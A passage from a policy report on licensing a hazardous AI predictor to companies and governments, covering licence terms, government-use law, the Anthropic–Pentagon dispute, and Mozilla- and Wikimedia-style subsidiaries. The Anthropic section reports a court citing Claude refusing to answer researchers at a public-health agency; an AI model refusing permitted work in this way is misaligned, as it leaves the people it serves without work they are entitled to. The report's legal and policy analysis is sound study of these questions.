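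The predictor is also ready to use when it arrives. A company that licenses a promising molecule still has years of trials ahead, and one that wants to sell a gene-edited crop has to grow it in fields where others can see it. But a company that receives the predictor's weights can copy them at almost no cost and start using them the same day, for good or bad purposes. The lab therefore has to do more of its checking before delivery.

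A lab can run a licensing programme without patents. The University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization* reports that 141 of the university's 273 licences in one survey were copyright licences, which cover software, data and educational materials. But because copyright in model weights is so doubtful, a lab would have to rely more on secrecy and contracts.

Arc Institute's *Nonexclusive Evaluation and License Agreement* shows how such a programme can work for an AI model. Arc, a nonprofit biology institute in California, licenses STATE, a model that predicts how cells behave. A company gets a free 90-day trial, then pays $10,000 a year if it has up to 250 staff and $75,000 if it has more. It can use the model for its own research and development but can't sell services based on it. The licence lasts one year and renews once. When it ends, the company has 15 days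 to destroy its copies and certify in writing that it has.

These short terms suit AI much better than Google's long exclusive period. Each customer needs a new licence within two years, and Arc can revise its conditions then. The licence also excludes new models, so Arc could attach stricter terms to a more capable successor. But the software is on GitHub, and Arc has to trust a former customer's certificate. The licence forbids breaking the law and using the technology for anything but its intended purpose. That might cover weapons work, but less clearly than a specific ban would.

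University licences sometimes let the licensee own its improvements. Under Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Sample copyright only exclusive software license*, Harvard keeps the original software and the licensee owns the derivative works it creates. Google similarly owned its improvements to Stanford's software. If the drug company owned the version it had trained further on its own compounds, it might argue that the safety conditions applied only to the original. Arc avoids this problem by applying its licence to every modified version. The lab could let the drug company own its data and its changes, but should state that the safety conditions apply to any model derived from the predictor.

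An AI lab can use the same invention disclosure and assessment process as a university, with a few extra questions. Researchers should describe the worst plausible misuse as well as the best market, and the lab should test for that misuse before anyone publishes the method or promises the weights to a customer. University offices already ask researchers about planned publications to protect patent rights, and an AI lab also has trade secrets to protect.

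The choice of licensee matters more than it does for most university inventions, because the lab can't retrieve every copy. The lab can also limit fields of use and reserve research rights, as universities do, but a field-of-use limit has to come with records that show what the company is doing. Exclusivity is harder to justify. The drug company doesn't need ten years of protection to make a finished model useful, and exclusive rights could keep a safety tool from others who need it. But each additional licensee who holds the weights adds to the risk of a leak. The lab should therefore license the guardrail widely, but if the predictor is dangerous, it may prefer a single licensee or hosted access for many.

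Universities use development milestones to make a slow company move faster, but an AI lab may want to use them to slow a company down. The lab could first let the company use the model on one machine for 1,000 test compounds, then across a whole department after a successful audit, and finally in its other laboratories. A company that failed the audit would stay at the earlier stage, so the lab could withhold wider access without having to take anything back.

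The lab also has to work quickly if its model will be out of date within a year. Harvard says ordinary licence negotiations can last more than six months and cost tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. In October 2026 it began offering eligible start-ups licences with preset terms, including one that covers AI algorithms, according to its Office of Technology Development's *Harvard Announces New Licensing Model to Help Startups Launch Faster*. It hopes to finish each deal within weeks. A lab could use a preset licence to make its safety conditions non-negotiable, so that a valuable customer can't bargain them away one at a time. It should still take as long as it needs to vet each customer.

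Licensing staff may be reluctant to spend time vetting applicants and monitoring licensees if the lab judges them by the usual numbers. The core questions in AUTM's survey for 2025 cover research spending, disclosures, patents, licences and income. Refusing a doubtful applicant or spending a week checking a licensee's logs improves none of these figures.

The fees may not pay for much checking. At Arc's prices, twenty small licensees and ten large ones would bring in $950,000 a year. Auditing each of them twice a year at $15,000 an audit would cost $900,000. The lab could charge licensees for the audits, audit only those with the most dangerous models, or use grants to pay for enforcement. Universities have had less need to spend money on this because few of their licences contain conditions that require such close supervision.

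## Licensing to governments

A defence ministry could have good reasons to license the predictor in the running example, such as learning which industrial chemicals would poison soldiers if an enemy shelled a factory, and which drugs could save them. The lab could offer the ministry the same contract it offers the drug company. But a government can often use patented or copyrighted work without the owner's consent, and it can limit what courts may order it to do. It can also classify its use of the model as secret, or change the law the contract depends on.

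### Paying instead of asking permission

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 (*Patent and copyright cases*), if the US federal government uses a patented invention without a licence, the owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction. The same applies if the government infringes a copyright, for example by copying software without permission.

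The rule also covers contractors that work for the government with its authorisation or consent. Congress wanted "to relieve the contractor entirely from liability of every kind" for infringing patents in government manufacturing, according to a Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. If an arms company used the lab's patented method for the Pentagon, the lab could claim payment from the government but could not stop the company from using it.

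A nonprofit that wins a patent case under § 1498 can also recover reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, unless the government's position was substantially justified. The copyright rule is less generous, guaranteeing only the minimum statutory damages, normally $750 per work, far less than a private company can owe for wilful infringement. Section 1498 also excludes claims that arise abroad, so the lab cannot use it to recover damages if American forces copy its software at a base in Germany.

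Section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, which are the lab's best protection for delivered weights, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. The lab still has its contract, though the remedy for breach of a federal contract is also money rather than an order to perform. The distinction between a condition and a covenant therefore matters much less when the licensee is the US government. Although the government can use a method it has read about in a patent, § 1498 does not oblige the lab to hand anything over, so the lab can still prevent the government from running its model by withholding the weights.

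Canada protects its federal government more directly. Under section 22 of the Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, a court may not grant an injunction or order specific performance against the Crown, and may only declare the parties' rights. The lab cannot obtain either remedy by suing an official instead. Even the wording that suits Canadian courts best, "must not run the Predictor without an Approved Guardrail", would not get the lab an injunction against a federal ministry. The government usually obeys a declaration, but an official who ignores one is not in contempt of court.

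Canada's Patent Act also lets the Commissioner of Patents authorise federal and provincial governments to use an invention in return for adequate payment. The government must normally first try to get a licence on reasonable terms, but it can skip that step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.

Section 13 of Germany's Patent Act suspends a patent to the extent that the federal government orders the invention to be used for public welfare. A top federal authority, such as the defence ministry, can order the same for national security. The owner can challenge the order in the Federal Administrative Court and is entitled to fair compensation. Section 13 does not override a contract, and German courts can order public bodies to keep their agreements. Enforcing a court order against them may be harder. When Bavaria defied a judgment on diesel traffic in Munich, the fines it paid went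 into its own budget, and in 2019 the EU's highest court had to consider whether a German court could jail officials instead.

### When a ministry breaks the three conditions

If the lab delivers the weights to the ministry, a team working on antidotes might disconnect the guardrail because it keeps blocking questions about nerve agents. The lab could then claim its own costs, such as the C$200,000 in the drug company's contract. An indemnity would be harder to get. American agencies generally cannot promise to cover unlimited claims by victims, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

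The ban on weapons work also needs new wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make small amounts of even the most dangerous chemicals for protective research, and a lab that wants to help develop antidotes has to allow this work too. The ministry can then give a lawful explanation for almost any request that a weapons programme would make.

Secrecy can defeat the claim altogether. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the US Navy were in a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The companies' defence depended on classified information, so the Supreme Court refused to decide that part of the dispute and left each side with what it already had. If a court did the same in a dispute over the predictor, the ministry would keep the weights.

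| Condition | What a court could still give the lab | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail stays on | In the United States, money. In Canada, money and a declaration. In Germany, possibly an order to restore the guardrail. | The lab can prove little loss, and the ministry may classify the logs. |
| No weapons work | The same, if the lab can prove the purpose. | The ministry can describe the work as protective and withhold the project register as secret. |
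| Incidents reach the lab within 72 hours | Money for the cost of a late report. In Canada, also a declaration that the ministry must report. | Secrecy law may forbid officials to tell the lab, which may never learn that it has a claim. |

The lab can reduce the secrecy problem by naming an auditor with a security clearance, but the ministry decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

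The best-documented conflict over a government's use of an AI model involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

#### Two limits on use

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for defence users was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two uses it prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

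Anthropic could not enforce either ban by technical means. After installation, it had no more control over the model than a lab that has delivered its weights. It could not see the department's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services.

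Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time to request an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

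#### The government's response

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security and lets the department exclude it from sensitive contracts. He also warned that he might instead treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

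Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the defence department to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

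More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

#### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the two statutes require challenges in different places. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism of the government and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence of that. On 4 March,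 a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product. The majority held that the statute does not require malice, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery.

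The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Lin had drawn different conclusions from what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

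The judges also disagreed about motive. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiation. The panel had already taken this position in April, when it called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

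On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

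For now, the California injunction blocks the first designation and Hegseth's wider ban on business with Anthropic, but the second designation remains in force. Defence contractors must remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

Neither court decided whether the government must obey a limit it has accepted, because Anthropic did not accuse it of breaking one. Judge Lin expressly left the department free to choose another supplier. The litigation therefore gives a lab some protection against punishment for refusing a government's terms, but does not help it enforce its own terms.

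The appeals ruling could also affect a lab that has never had a public dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A guardrail that blocks questions about nerve agents is such a restriction. If the department designated the lab, the drug company in the example might have to stop using the predictor in its research for the Pentagon.

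### Who should decide what a ministry may do?

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the directors of an AI company or a nonprofit lab. Elected authorities and the officials they appoint also answer for soldiers' lives, and a commander may have no time to ask whether a supplier's terms permit an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit's majority also thought that balancing the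 risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility.

One reply is that a supplier who refuses to sell for a certain purpose has no veto, since the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Another reply is that "any lawful use" limits a ministry very little when its own lawyers interpret the law, sometimes in secret, and the legislature has yet to consider what the technology makes possible. In the running example, such a clause would keep the treaty ban on chemical weapons but remove the guardrail condition, the project register and the duty to ask before running a search for toxic compounds, because no law requires those three.

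OpenAI's contracts suggest that the department will accept some limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company said its contracts do not allow its technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. The company added that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". If these clauses forbid anything the law allows, it is hard to see why Anthropic's two limits were intolerable, but the clauses add little protection if they only restate the law. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to his staff and called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day the government broke with his company.

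The accountability argument is persuasive against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but much less so against a fixed ban that both sides sign before delivery, because an accountable official has agreed to the ban. It also doesn't justify punishing a company that declines to sign. But a lab should expect a defence ministry to see even a fixed ban as a risk, and should write the ban so that an officer can apply it without calling the lab.

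### Governments as funders

By accepting a grant, a lab can give a government rights in its models before any ministry asks for a licence. Under standard terms, the US government receives a free, irrevocable, non-exclusive licence to use inventions made with its money, in addition to its march-in rights. It usually gets a similar right to use copyrighted work for federal purposes and to let others do so. These rights do not depend on the lab's safety conditions.

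Other funders reserve fewer rights. Canada's federal research councils claim no ownership of the results they fund. The EU's Horizon Europe programme leaves ownership with the recipient, gives EU institutions free access for non-commercial policy work, and can let the European Commission object to transfers of results outside Europe. German federal research grants generally also leave ownership with the recipient but oblige it to exploit the results. A lab that decides its predictor is too dangerous to license could breach that duty.

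A broad licence for "government purposes" is the greater danger. If a health ministry's grant paid for the predictor and included such a licence, the same country's defence ministry might claim the right to use it without accepting any of the three conditions. Even if the lab refused to sign a contract with the defence ministry, it might have no legal ground to object to that use.

Little is known about the terms of Canada's and Germany's funding for LawZero. BetaKit reports that two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide the computing infrastructure in Canada. In February 2026 the two governments signed a declaration that, according to the Government of Canada, lists faster "AI research and commercialization" among the aims of their cooperation. The declaration is a statement of intent rather than a grant agreement. Neither the governments nor LawZero have announced who will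 own the results, whether the two countries' armed forces may use them, or whether LawZero needs permission to license them abroad.

A funder's rights come from the grant agreement, so LawZero's nonprofit form will not settle these matters. LawZero could ask for a clause that limits any government licence to research and the testing of AI systems, and applies LawZero's safety conditions to every ministry that uses a model. It could also ask to exclude from the licence any work it finished before the grant. It should ask before it comes to depend on staff and computers paid for by the grant.

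### What works better than a lawsuit

If the lab hosts the model, it can stop a ministry's misuse by switching off the service, without needing an injunction. Canada's ban on injunctions against the Crown then matters much less. A food safety agency or a public hospital might accept this arrangement, especially if the lab promised several months' notice before a shutdown for anything short of a dangerous breach.

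A defence ministry probably would not let a supplier keep control of a military system. When Poland bought Maven, a battlefield analysis system made by the American company Palantir, in November 2026, its defence minister insisted that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Poland would "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands", according to press reports relayed in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Nobody has independently confirmed that claim. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a difficulty, because a supplier that can switch off a military system is easier to describe as a supply-chain risk than one that only trained it.

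Staged delivery can give the lab some influence even without an off switch. The lab could first deliver a smaller model that covers only common industrial chemicals, then supply the full predictor after a cleared auditor has checked a year of logs. *This Week in Palantalk* points out about Poland that holding the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software. But a ministry, like a company, may stop needing updates, so the lab should never deliver a model whose misuse it could not tolerate.

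Another government can sometimes press for terms that the lab cannot. Canada's nuclear trade with India shows both the value of agreements between governments and how they fail. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor on a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada could not undo the test, but it could withhold further supplies. It stopped its nuclear cooperation with India and afterwards insisted that buyers rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it.

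Canada and Germany could make a similar agreement about LawZero's models. Neither would receive the weights without the other's consent, and each could send inspectors with security clearances to see how the other used them. A German inspector could examine a classified Canadian project that LawZero's staff might never hear about. The agreement would not protect a condition that both governments wanted to drop, for example while fighting a war as allies. Adding a third country with different interests would make that less likely but would also slow every decision.

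The lab can also refuse, which is easiest before delivery, while the ministry has no copy of the model and no project that depends on it. Anthropic refused new terms after the department had used Claude for well over a year and contractors had built it into their own products, so the government had many ways to hurt the company. A small lab could publish a policy, before any ministry applies, that it will not deliver weights for classified work it cannot audit. A government might still try to compel it with emergency powers, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. But a lab with no defence contracts and no need for the ministry's grant has much less to lose by refusing.

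## Setting up a wholly owned commercial subsidiary

So far the lab has signed every contract itself, so a research organisation has to handle sales, support and billing. It could instead form a company for this work and keep all the shares, as the Mozilla Foundation has done for more than twenty years with the company behind the Firefox browser.

### Why Mozilla formed a company

The Mozilla Foundation is a Californian nonprofit with a charity's tax exemption. By the summer of 2005 Firefox had almost 10 per cent of the browser market, and search companies were paying Mozilla for searches made through it. Mitchell Baker, the Foundation's president, explained in *Organizing the Mozilla Project* (2005) that lawyers understood how nonprofit law applied to museums and universities but not to a nonprofit that distributed consumer software. The Foundation found it hard to tell which deals it could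 make with companies and which kinds of revenue were appropriate.

On 3 August 2005 the Mozilla Foundation announced the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that would develop and distribute Firefox. Baker described it in *Mozilla Foundation and Corporation* as a normal company with an unusual shareholder. The Foundation wants a healthy web rather than the financial return most shareholders want, so the company satisfies its owner by serving the public. American corporate law broadly supports her description. Delaware's highest court held in *Anadarko v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988) that the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary should manage it in the interests of its parent.

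The Foundation's board appoints the Corporation's board, according to Mozilla's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, published at the launch. The first three directors were Baker, the software developer Christopher Blizzard and Reid Hoffman, the head of LinkedIn. About 36 people went to work for the Corporation, and only three stayed at the Foundation. The Corporation offered its employees no stock options.

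The Mozilla Foundation kept the Mozilla trademarks and other intellectual property and licensed them to the Corporation, according to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*. It also kept control over who could change the official source code. The trademarks mattered most, because Firefox is open source and anyone could copy the code. An AI lab with secret weights should keep the weights as well as the trademarks. It should also keep enough engineers to test the models, because a parent with three employees would struggle to check whether a company of 36 had weakened a guardrail.

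### The audit of Mozilla's search income

A US charity normally pays no tax on royalties, which are payments for the use of a right such as a patent or trademark. It does pay tax on income from a regular business unrelated to its charitable purpose. Mozilla argued that its search income from Google consisted of royalties, according to The Register's *Mozilla gets away with $1.5m tax bill in Googlebucks settlement*. That income could also count as payment for a service, since Mozilla made Google the default search engine and sent it Firefox's users. The distinction mattered because Google provided $66 million of Mozilla's $77 million in revenue in 2007.

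The Foundation had started a reserve in 2005 in case the tax authorities disputed the tax treatment of search income it had received directly. The Internal Revenue Service opened an audit in 2008. In November 2012 Baker announced that the Foundation had settled for $1.5 million and could now use its $15 million reserve, which the uncertainty had tied up for years. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the search payments were royalties.

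A lab that licenses a predictor may face the same dispute. A fee for permission to run the weights resembles a royalty, but a fee that also covers hosting, technical support and weekly guardrail updates is at least partly payment for services. Ordinary safety checks should do less to weaken the lab's claim that the fee is a royalty. In a 1981 ruling, the Internal Revenue Service accepted that a trademark owner could approve the quality of its licensees' products and still receive royalties. If the lab puts a large support business into a taxable company, a later dispute is more likely to concern the company's tax bill than the lab's own exemption.

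### Mozilla's latest accounts

In 2024, the latest year with accounts, the Mozilla Foundation and its companies took in $680 million and spent $588 million, about half of it on software development, according to Clubic's *50 millions d'utilisateurs perdus, Mozilla investit 1 milliard $ pour défier Google*. Search royalties brought in $498 million, investments $95 million, and subscriptions and advertising $66 million.

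Clubic puts Google's share of Mozilla's revenue at about 86 per cent. That is plausible as a share of the $564 million from search, subscriptions and advertising, and would mean Google paid about $485 million, or 71 per cent of Mozilla's total income of $680 million. It can't be a share of the total, because 86 per cent of $680 million is $585 million, more than all the search royalties combined.

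The Mozilla Corporation paid the Mozilla Foundation $23 million in 2024 to use its trademarks, about 4 per cent of what Mozilla's customers paid. Most of the rest stays in the companies to pay for Firefox and other products. This follows the 2005 plan, under which all income serves the Foundation's goals whichever organisation holds it.

The royalty is a small expense for the Corporation but a large source of income for the Foundation. In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million from donors, grant-makers and governments, according to Mozilla. Its charitable programmes therefore also depend indirectly on Google.

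### What full ownership has and hasn't protected

Full ownership has protected the Corporation from a hostile takeover, and no outside shareholder can demand higher profits. If its managers abandon the Foundation's aims, the Foundation can appoint directors who will replace them.

But owning the subsidiary gives the Foundation no power over its biggest customer, Google. In 2024 an American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He later declined to ban its payments for being the default search engine, and in August 2026 the Department of Justice asked the federal appeals court in Washington to impose the ban (Belfiore, *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*, 2026). Mozilla warned that without these payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would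 Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026). A group of states also asked for the ban in October (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The department and Google requested a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Mozilla has an interest in making the danger of losing Google as a customer sound serious, but its accounts make the warning credible. Mozilla (2025) reported about $1.4 billion in reserves, no debt and planned spending of about $650 million for 2026. Clubic lists $1.09 billion of those reserves as investments, which could cover about 20 months of spending with no other income. Mozilla could look for new customers in that time, but few could replace Google.

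The same dependence could stop a lab from enforcing its safety conditions. Suppose the lab's subsidiary earns C$10 million a year, C$7 million of it from the drug company, and spends C$8 million. If the drug company disconnects the guardrail, the lab, which owns every share, can order the subsidiary to suspend the licence the same day, but the subsidiary would then lose C$5 million a year. With C$5 million in reserve, it could survive for a year without the customer. With no reserve, the lab might have to choose between overlooking the breach and closing the subsidiary.

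#### Mozilla.ai turns to revenue

The need for money can change a subsidiary even when it has no outside investors. The Mozilla Foundation set up Mozilla.ai in 2023 with $30 million to build open and trustworthy AI. John Dickerson, who became its chief executive in March 2025, told SiliconANGLE that it had started as "more of a pure R&D lab". SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025) reports that his task was to turn it into a business with revenue and outside capital, so that it no longer relied only on the Foundation.

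Until then Mozilla.ai had mainly made free tools for developers, such as one that lets a program switch between language models. Its first commercial product, planned for October 2025, would let office workers automate repetitive tasks by describing them in plain language. It would use Mozilla.ai's open-source components but would not itself be open source. Dickerson also planned to raise money from investors in early 2026.

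Those were plans, and they don't show that Mozilla.ai has abandoned its purpose. But before it had sold any shares to outsiders, the company had already decided to keep part of its work closed. A lab that wants its subsidiary to accept slower growth for the sake of safety has to give it enough money to do so, or the subsidiary's managers will look for money elsewhere.

### Wikimedia Enterprise and the right to say no

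The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, depends much less on its commercial arm. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles for free, including AI companies that train models on them. But collecting millions of pages with automated programs is slow for the companies and expensive for the Foundation, which runs the servers. Wikimedia Enterprise, launched in 2021, sells companies a fast feed of the same articles with a guaranteed level of service.

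Google became Wikimedia Enterprise's first major customer in 2022. In January 2026 the business named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers, according to The Tech Portal's *Wikimedia celebrates 25 years of Wikipedia with major Big Tech revenue partnerships* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* (2026) lists 16 paying customers at the end of June 2026. Revenue rose by 58 per cent over the year to $13.1 million, and expenses were $5.7 million, leaving a profit of $7.4 million. Since 2022 the business has repaid the Foundation's initial investment and earned a further $8 million.

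Wikimedia Enterprise provides only 5.3 per cent of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue. The Foundation caps that share at 30 per cent, or about $74 million on the latest figures, so that most of its money still comes from small donations. A lab could adopt a similar cap and also limit how much revenue comes from any one customer. Wikimedia has no per-customer limit, and according to its report, a few large contracts can change Enterprise's revenue dramatically.

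The Foundation also assesses human-rights risks before it lets a customer use the paid service. It notifies its board before signing contracts that are unusually large or raise legal or reputational concerns. It can turn a customer away, but a company that fails the review can still copy Wikipedia for free. A lab that published its weights and sold a faster hosted version would have the same problem.

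Unlike the Mozilla Corporation, Enterprise operates through a limited liability company, Wikimedia LLC, which the Foundation owns. American tax law normally treats such a company as part of its owner, and a charity pays no tax on business related to its purpose. That probably explains why Enterprise owed only about $9,000 in income tax on a $7.4 million profit. A lab could use the same form if selling access clearly furthered its mission. If it didn't, the profit would count as the lab's own unrelated business income, and too much of that could endanger its tax exemption.

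### Building the subsidiary

#### Board approval and separate management

Before the lab forms the company, its board should approve a written purpose, a budget and the safety conditions that the company must impose on customers. The board should also decide in advance what would make it close the company, because many people will oppose closing a profitable business.

The company then needs its own directors, bank account, books and contracts. If the lab pays the company's bills from its own account and signs letters in the company's name, victims may persuade a court to ignore the separation and hold the lab liable. The lab can still share directors with the company. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that shared directors and ordinary supervision don't by themselves make a parent liable for its subsidiary. But a parent can be liable for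 what its own people do in running the subsidiary's plant, so if the lab's chemists approve individual requests to the predictor, the lab may be liable for their mistakes. It may accept that risk to have the checks done well, but it should buy insurance.

Shared directors can tell each board what the other is doing, but they also have divided loyalties. In 2005, two of the five directors Mozilla named for the Foundation, Mitchell Baker and Brendan Eich, held senior jobs at the Corporation. The majority did not work for the company they supervised. An AI lab's board needs such a majority too, because it may have to vote on ending the contract that pays the company's managers.

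The two organisations can still share lawyers, accountants and computers if the company pays for what it uses. Wikimedia charges Enterprise a 15 per cent overhead for such services.

#### The licence from parent to subsidiary

The lab should license the predictor to the company rather than transfer ownership. If the company later fails, its creditors can claim only what the licence gave it. The lab should also set arm's-length terms, meaning terms that two unconnected organisations would accept, because tax authorities can adjust a price that artificially shifts profit between the lab and the company.

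The licence should require the subsidiary to put the three safety conditions into every customer contract and to give the lab the right to enforce them directly, because the subsidiary's managers might rather renew the drug company's contract than sue it. The lab is unlikely to sue a company it wholly owns, but the written terms will matter if the lab ever sells its shares.

#### Reserved powers

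A company's directors normally manage it, while the shareholders elect them. As sole shareholder, the lab can usually remove directors by signing a resolution, but dismissing a board is a clumsy way to stop one sale. The articles, the company's founding rules, can instead list decisions that need the lab's consent, known as reserved powers. For the predictor, the company should need consent to:

- deliver weights to any customer, instead of hosting the model for it;
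- waive a safety condition or approve a new version of the guardrail;
- issue shares, stock options or debt that a lender can convert into shares;
- sell its business, or offer the licence as security for a loan;
- sign a contract that would make one customer responsible for more than a quarter of its revenue;
- appoint or dismiss the person in charge of safety.

The company's own board can decide on prices, advertising and most hiring. If the lab reserved those decisions too, it would slow the company down and make it look less like a separate business. The articles should also say what happens if the lab does not answer a request. For example, the company might treat ten working days of silence as consent to a loan but as refusal of a request to deliver weights.

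Canadian company law lets a sole shareholder take over some or all of the directors' powers by signing a declaration. A lab that does this also takes on the duties and liabilities that go with those powers.

Reserved powers bind the company's managers but may not protect the lab if a manager acts without permission. A contract to deliver the weights may bind the company even if a sales director signed it without permission, provided the customer reasonably believed the director had authority. The company's standard terms should therefore state that it can deliver weights only with the lab's signature.

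#### A trademark licence that lapses

Mozilla has used its trademark to control changes to software that anyone may copy. In 2006 it told the developers of Debian, a free operating system, that they could use the Firefox name only if they used Mozilla's official logo and got its approval for their changes. Debian renamed its modified browser Iceweasel and did not return to the Firefox name until 2016. Mozilla protected its name without suing, but anyone could still use the code.

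An AI lab could tie its name to the guardrail with a clause like this:

> The Company may use the Lab's name for the Predictor only with copies that contain an Approved Guardrail. This permission ends automatically if the Company supplies a copy without one, or learns that a customer has disconnected the guardrail and does not suspend that customer within 24 hours. The Company must require its distributors to accept the same terms.

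If the company kept using the name after the permission ended, the lab could sue for trademark infringement. It would be easier to get an injunction than with a copyright claim, because since 2020 US law has presumed that trademark infringement causes irreparable harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. US law also expects trademark owners to check the quality of what licensees sell under their name, and an owner that never does can lose the mark. Regular guardrail tests would therefore help protect the trademark as well as the public.

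Withdrawing the right to use the lab's name works best against a company that resells the predictor. A hospital might refuse to buy the model under an unfamiliar name, even if the same company had sold it under the lab's name a week earlier. Losing the name would matter less to the drug company, which uses the predictor in its own laboratories and can call it anything it likes.

The lab may also be reluctant to withdraw its name, because a parent that gets most of its income from trademark royalties, as the Mozilla Foundation seems to, would lose that income. Making termination automatic after a breach helps, because nobody has to vote to give up the income. The lab could still waive the breach afterwards, so it might give the power to waive to a committee of directors who have no role in fundraising.

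### How $10 million of profit reaches an American lab

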